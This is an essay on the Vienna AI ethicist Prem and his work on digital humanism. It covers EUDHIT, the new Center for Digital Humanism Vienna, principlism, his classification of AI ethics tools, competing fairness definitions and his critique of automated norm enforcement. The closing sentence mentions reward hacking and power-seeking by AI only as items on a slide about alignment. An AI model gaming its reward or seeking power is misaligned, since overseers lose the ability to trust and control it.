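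Prem coordinates EUDHIT from Vienna, according to APA-OTS's *Digitaler Humanismus gibt Orientierung für Europas digitale Zukunft* (2026), a press release from his own Association. The CORDIS entry indirectly supports this by listing the coordinator as a small or medium-sized company in Vienna, which fits eutema. TU Wien lists EUDHIT among its digital humanism projects. KInIT contributes training, symposia and networking events for companies, according to KInIT's *EUDHIT*.

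The project has so far produced a plain-language version of the Vienna Manifesto in English and German. In October 2025 it held its first symposium, where companies presented success stories. These may persuade other companies, but they don't show how often the same approach fails. The planned indicators could be more informative if they also cover the power of large firms. That power is harder to measure than, say, website accessibility, and measuring it would probably be less welcome to the businesses that EUDHIT wants to attract.

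Vienna also hosted a Digital Humanism Conference in May 2025 and a separate research conference, with published proceedings, in November. Prem chaired the next Digital Humanism Conference, "Orientation in turbulent times", at the Austrian Academy of Sciences from 24 to 26 June 2026. He counted about 400 registrations and 120 speakers, as News.at reported in *Orientierung in turbulenter Zeit* (2026).

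The main speakers included the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine learning ethics team before Elon Musk bought the company. She told the press that the platform's later history showed why self-regulation does not work. Prem repeated his fourth principle, that technology is not fate, but added that it could become fate if people give in to the extreme convenience many AI applications promise. In the 2024 paper he had put most of the blame on companies, but here he also held users partly responsible.

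### The Center for Digital Humanism Vienna

In 2024 Prem wrote that digital humanism was not yet a discipline, partly because it had no institutes of its own. On the first day of the 2026 conference, the University of Vienna, TU Wien, the Vienna University of Economics and Business and the Central European University announced that they were founding a joint institute, the Center for Digital Humanism Vienna, with money from the city and the federal government. The center is meant to coordinate large interdisciplinary projects, advise politicians and public administrators, and run conferences and fellowships. The research groups will stay at the universities.

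The founders plan to run the Center for ten years and expect it to employ 15 to 20 people when fully running, according to News.at. They hope to raise about €1 million a year in research grants and commissions at first, and later €2.5 to 3 million. The Center will therefore depend partly on outside clients, who could push it towards the practical work that Prem found lacking or towards topics they prefer.

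Peter Knees, who co-wrote the manifesto, is the Center's designated director. None of the June 2026 announcements gives Prem a post there. He spoke at the Center's presentation as chair of the conference and of the Association, and the City of Vienna's release, APA-OTS's *Neues Center for Digital Humanism Vienna stärkt Wien als internationale Hauptstadt* (2026), quotes him only as the conference's organiser. The Association promises close cooperation with the Center in its own release, so Prem will probably deal with the Center from outside, as the Association's chair.

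## AI ethics: from principles to practice, 2021 to 2026

### The philosophy post

In 2021, Prem began postdoctoral research at the University of Vienna on ethical and epistemological questions of AI. A university project called "Entrepreneurs as role models" supported the work, and he continued to work as a consultant at eutema.

Prem's post at the University of Vienna has probably ended, but the university gives no end date and lists him as a postdoc on an undated page. His September 2025 lecture slides, *Ethical and Philosophical Foundations of Digital Humanism*, still gave the Institute of Philosophy as a contact address. His 2026 lecture, *Fragile Humans, Powerful Machines*, listed eutema as his only affiliation, and some recent biographical notes describe the university post in the past tense.

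### Principles without instructions

Principlism is an approach to ethics that reasons from a few general principles. It became established in medicine after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. The Belmont Report of 1979 named three principles for researchers. Respect for persons meant asking for informed consent, beneficence meant weighing risks against benefits, and justice meant selecting test subjects fairly. The ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress used four principles: autonomy, beneficence, justice and non-maleficence, the duty not to do harm. Many AI frameworks use the same four and add explicability, meaning that people should be able to understand what a system does and why.

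Scholars who compared these frameworks found much the same principles in all of them, but in his textbook chapter on ethical AI, Prem explains why an engineer still doesn't know what to build. A system that looks for cancer in medical images might work better with a complete history of the patient's sexually transmitted diseases. Using that history would then serve beneficence but conflict with privacy, and the frameworks do not rank the two. Explicability is also hard to put into practice. The engineer could print out the exact calculation that produced a diagnosis, but no patient would consider that an explanation, and some techniques that make a model easier to understand also make it less accurate.

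A principle may not determine how to design a system, even when it conflicts with no other principle. A system that advises overweight patients could benefit them by recommending exercise, a diet or surgery. Prem also asks whether a system made of ethical components is itself ethical. For example, a bank could use a fair program to choose its borrowers and then charge all of them ruinous interest.

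Doctors have similar principles, but they also have ethics boards, rules for patients who cannot decide for themselves, and standard cases that students learn. Prem argues that AI ethics adopted the list of principles without the institutions that make it usable.

In December 2022, Prem and the media scholar Luke Munn held a public discussion called "The Uselessness of AI Ethics". In their abstract (TU Wien Informatics, 2022), they describe AI ethics principles as often meaningless and vague, with no way to enforce them in an industry that often ignores ethics. They also ask whether the many new tools for ethical AI would solve the problem. Prem had already submitted a paper about those tools.

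### Sorting the tools

Prem (2023), in *From ethical AI frameworks to tools*, built on *From What to How* (2019), in which Morley, Floridi and colleagues collected more than 100 tools and methods and sorted them mainly by ethical issue. Prem used their 106 references, about 60% of them academic papers, without searching for newer ones, and sorted them by what they offer a developer. He excluded four from the analysis, including two that were no longer online. Some references propose more than one approach, so he counted 137 approaches in total.

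| Class | What it offers a developer | Approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Overviews of the issues, case studies | 16 |
| Notions | Concepts, checklists, metrics, and forms for describing data or models | 40 |
| Procedures | Process models, guidelines, standards | 9 |
| Code | Algorithms, design patterns, software | 53 |
| Infrastructure | Data sets, online communities | 7 |
| Education | Training and tutorials | 4 |
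| Measures after completion | Audits, licences that restrict use | 6 |

(His counts by category add up to 135, two short of his total.)

Code is the largest class, with 39% of the approaches. More than half of the issues that the references cover are privacy, fairness or explainability, and developers mostly address these with algorithms and software. Approaches to broader concerns tend to be conceptual frameworks. Prem suggests that engineers work on fairness and explainability because they can treat both as properties of the program. An engineer can tune a classifier if fairness is one of its features, but tuning won't settle the question of who should get credit in a society.

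Prem also divided the development of an AI system into nine steps, from the business case to monitoring after release. He found no clear examples of tools for pre-processing data or for monitoring, and few for deployment. The pre-processing gap is surprising because IBM's fairness toolkit, which is in the sample, includes methods for reweighting data before training. The monitoring gap is more convincing, and more serious, because a system can pass every test and still cause harm once people rely on it.

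Issues such as democratic control, environmental impact, the low-paid workers who label data, and existential threats hardly appear. Prem doubts that a software library could deal with any of them. He points instead to the engineering of aircraft and nuclear power stations, where designers follow strict rules and need certification because a failure could be catastrophic.

The percentages describe a collection that other people made in 2019, before chatbots were in general use, so they are a poor guide to the tools available now. Prem was the sole author and does not report that anyone else checked his sorting, which he admits was difficult in places. Most importantly, he recorded what each tool's makers said it did, but he did not test whether it worked.

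Prem proposes that AI ethics copy medicine more thoroughly. Developers would agree on a set of standard situations, publish good solutions for each and argue about them until a practice emerges. By 2025 his list included credit rating, recruitment, school admission, dynamic pricing and fraud detection. The plan is sensible for a system that does one job, but harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which may help with a job application and give medical advice within the same hour.

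### Fairness, from statement to tool

Suppose a bank wants its lending program to treat men and women fairly. The program has learned from old decisions, which may have been biased. Before anyone can write code, the bank has to say what "fairly" means, and Prem (2024), in the lecture slides *AI and other ethics*, goes through several definitions from the research literature. Three of them are:

- **Demographic parity:** men and women have the same approval rate.
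- **Equal opportunity:** among applicants who would repay, men and women have the same approval rate.
- **Predictive equality:** among applicants who would default, men and women have the same refusal rate.

Demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality can be incompatible, though each sounds reasonable. Suppose 80% of male applicants and 60% of female applicants would repay. Let *t* be the share of reliable applicants the program approves, and *f* the share of future defaulters it approves. Equal opportunity requires *t* to be the same for both sexes, and predictive equality requires *f* to be the same. The approval rate is then 0.8*t* + 0.2*f* for men and 0.6*t* + 0.4*f* for women. Demographic parity requires these rates to be equal, which happens only if *t* = *f*. The program would then approve reliable applicants and future defaulters at the same rate, so its predictions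 would be worthless.

The bank therefore has to give something up. It could drop predictive equality and also approve some women who would default, but it may then charge every borrower more to cover the losses. Prem also mentions this cost.

The tools apply only after this choice. An algorithm can push the model towards the chosen definition during training. An audit toolkit can measure how far the model still is from it, and developers can use a "model card", a short standard description of the model, to inform users of the remaining bias. Prem is wary of relying on such descriptions because they pass the ethical decision on to the user. But he accepts that they are sometimes the best option, for example when a medical system has too little data on women and collecting more would take too long.

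The bank can't avoid the question by ignoring it either, since any program that grants loans will treat the two groups in some way. The right answer for loans may also be wrong elsewhere. Prem compares university admission with pilot licences. A university may admit women on easier terms to make up for past disadvantage, but nobody wants an easier flying test, so an airline has to help women in some other way. He concludes that fairness is partly a political matter, which is hard to dispute given its different definitions.

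### Whether developers use the tools

There is little evidence on this. Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025) write in *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* that practitioners have not adopted AI ethics as quickly as scholars have published on it. They name abstract language, poor accessibility and too little practical guidance as common barriers. Prem had argued much the same from the documents alone. In response, they designed an open-source tool with people from industry.

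Developers may well be more willing to use a tool that their colleagues helped to design, but they may still build the same product. To find out whether a tool changes what developers build, researchers would have to compare the products of teams that used it with those of similar teams that did not. Many ethics tools rely on developers to assess themselves, and a team that treats ethics as a checklist can tick every box without changing its product, so a completed form is weak evidence that a tool made a difference. By 2024, health care had enough practical guides for Kijewski, Ronchi and Vayena (2024) to review them in *The rise of checkbox AI ethics*.

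### When machines enforce the rules

On 8 November 2023 Prem gave a lecture called "Ethics of AI: Good AI Versus the Totalitarian Enforcement of Norms" at OFAI, where he had started his research career. OFAI (2023) announced that the lecture would look critically at "technical solutionism", the habit of treating every problem as one that technology can solve, and at the totalitarian tendencies of AI that enforces norms. Prem set out the argument more fully in his 2024 slides.

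Prem worries about AI that works as intended. The law usually lets people act and punishes them afterwards. For example, a driver who breaks the speed limit may get a fine. A digital system can make the offence impossible, and Prem asks whether we want a society that does this with traffic, property and speech.

His favourite example is the rental e-scooter. In the 2026 lecture he quotes one company whose scooters detect when they are on the pavement and alert the rider: "We basically nudge riders towards a more appropriate behaviour." Another advertises "highly accurate geofencing", which compares the scooter's position with a digital map and controls its speed accordingly. Prem puts such designs on a scale from complete autonomy through shared responsibility, guidance, persuasion and paternalism to regulation and enforcement. The alert belongs somewhere in the middle, and automatic speed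 control is at the far end.

Prem has five objections to this kind of enforcement. It limits personal autonomy and removes what some people regard as a right to break the law. It ignores exceptional circumstances, such as a rider fleeing an attacker, and prevents people from protesting against a rule by breaking it. It also takes no account of mistakes or intentions, so a positioning error of a few metres can slow down a rider who is on the road.

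The case of René Carmille, one of Prem's heroes, supports Prem's view better than the scooter example does. Carmille ran the statistical service in Vichy France and belonged to the Resistance. From 1941 to 1944 he delayed the use of the service's registry to identify Jews, and he tampered with the punch-card machines to limit what the census cards recorded. He died in Dachau in 1945. Prem presents him as a model of courage and technical judgement, in line with the university project on role models. Carmille could obstruct the state only because its machines depended on people who could work slowly and badly, and he would have had far less opportunity to sabotage an automatic registry.

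### The case for enforcement

Prem himself raises the main counterargument, which is that geofencing could prevent some harms that fines cannot. In April 2017 a terrorist drove a lorry into a crowd in Stockholm, and geofencing could stop vehicles from entering such streets at speed. A fine would not deter a driver who expects to die, and it does little to help a pedestrian who has already been injured.

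The 2026 lecture contains another argument for enforcement, perhaps unintentionally. Prem says that human fragility is not a defect and that it creates a duty of care. He says technology should protect people "how they are - not how they might be". People do ride too fast on pavements, where others are old or cannot see them coming. A speed cap delays the rider by a minute and protects the more fragile party. It also treats all riders alike, while police officers don't always do so.

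Prem's objections are much stronger for rules about speech than for rules about a rider's speed, which is easy to measure and where intention rarely matters. An upload filter has to judge pictures and words by their outward form, although their meaning depends on context. Prem's example is Caravaggio's painting *Amor Vincit Omnia*, which shows a naked boy as Cupid. A program that equates nudity with pornography would delete it, but exempting all paintings would let through other images that should be blocked.

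"Totalitarian" is also a strong word for a cap on a scooter's speed. Prem concedes that what he calls "technototalitarianism" lacks a party, a dictator and a system of terror. He reserves the term for technical power over the whole of state, culture and society that leaves no possibility of acting against set norms. No single speed cap comes close to this. His case therefore depends on many small limits adding up, which is plausible but would need evidence that one limit makes the next more likely. A practical test would be whether people can override a limit in an emergency and vote to abolish it, which would fit his description of digital humanism as human autonomy plus democracy.

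### Recommender systems and entrepreneurs

Recommender systems can influence people without forbidding anything, by choosing what they see. In *Digital Humanism and Norms in Recommender Systems*, a short position paper for a workshop in Singapore, Prem, Neidhardt and colleagues (2023) argue that such systems already follow a norm, which is often the owner's profit. The owner learns about users from their behaviour and uses that knowledge to steer them, which produces more knowledge. Users can't see what goal the system serves.

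Prem and colleagues mainly propose separating personalisation from the streaming service. Listeners would keep a profile of their musical taste outside the streaming company, correct its errors and take it to a competitor. Companies would also have to tell users what their recommendations are designed to maximise. They see the EU's Digital Services Act as a first step, because it requires very large platforms to offer recommendations that do not use profiling.

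The proposal would weaken a company's hold on its customers, but most people never change their settings, and a portable profile could reveal a lot if it leaked. Prem and colleagues also think that algorithms should not make some recommendations at all. They mention a system that might advise carers to stop caring for an elderly person based on predicted life expectancy.

Prem addressed companies more directly in a 2025 book chapter, "Managing Entrepreneurial AI Ethics Risks". In slides on the same subject from that September, he presents ethical failings as business risks. Bias, for instance, leads to complaints and bad publicity, and a company can reduce the risk by testing its system and correcting the model. This gives managers with no interest in philosophy a reason to act, but only on harms that customers, courts or journalists notice. A company may face no business risk if the harm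 it does goes unnoticed or falls on people who are not its customers.

In one entry in the slides, Prem recommends good relations with the regulator for a company whose own concentration of power has become a problem. He adds elsewhere that links to policymakers can help "to steer regulation". This is normal advice from a consultant, but it fits poorly with the rest of his work because digital humanists, including Prem, usually want regulators to steer companies.

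### Regulation and very capable AI

Prem supports regulation, mainly as a limit on power. In the 2026 lecture he lists it first among the ways to restrain IT systems and their owners, followed by giving users more control and "divide and conquer", which presumably means breaking up large companies or their services. The recommender paper likewise argues that the state and society make the law, not companies, markets or technologies.

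He is less enthusiastic about the details of the EU's AI Act, which bans a few uses of AI and sets stricter duties for riskier systems. He notes that legal scholars have criticised its definitions, its fine distinctions and its reliance on companies to report on themselves. He would like AI companies to learn from industries with more experience of danger, such as drug makers, which face frequent outside audits, and airlines, whose staff can report errors confidentially. He also complains that very little regulation protects freedom, for example by giving people a right to publish when a platform's filter has removed their post.

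Prem thus wants strict rules for companies and some leeway for individuals. These aims can conflict. For example, cities often require rental firms to cap the speed of their scooters, which regulates companies, as Prem recommends, but also subjects riders to the automatic enforcement he warns about.

Prem has said little of substance about risks from very capable AI, beyond naming existential threats as a neglected issue in his 2023 review and listing problems such as reward hacking and power-seeking on a 2024 slide about alignment.
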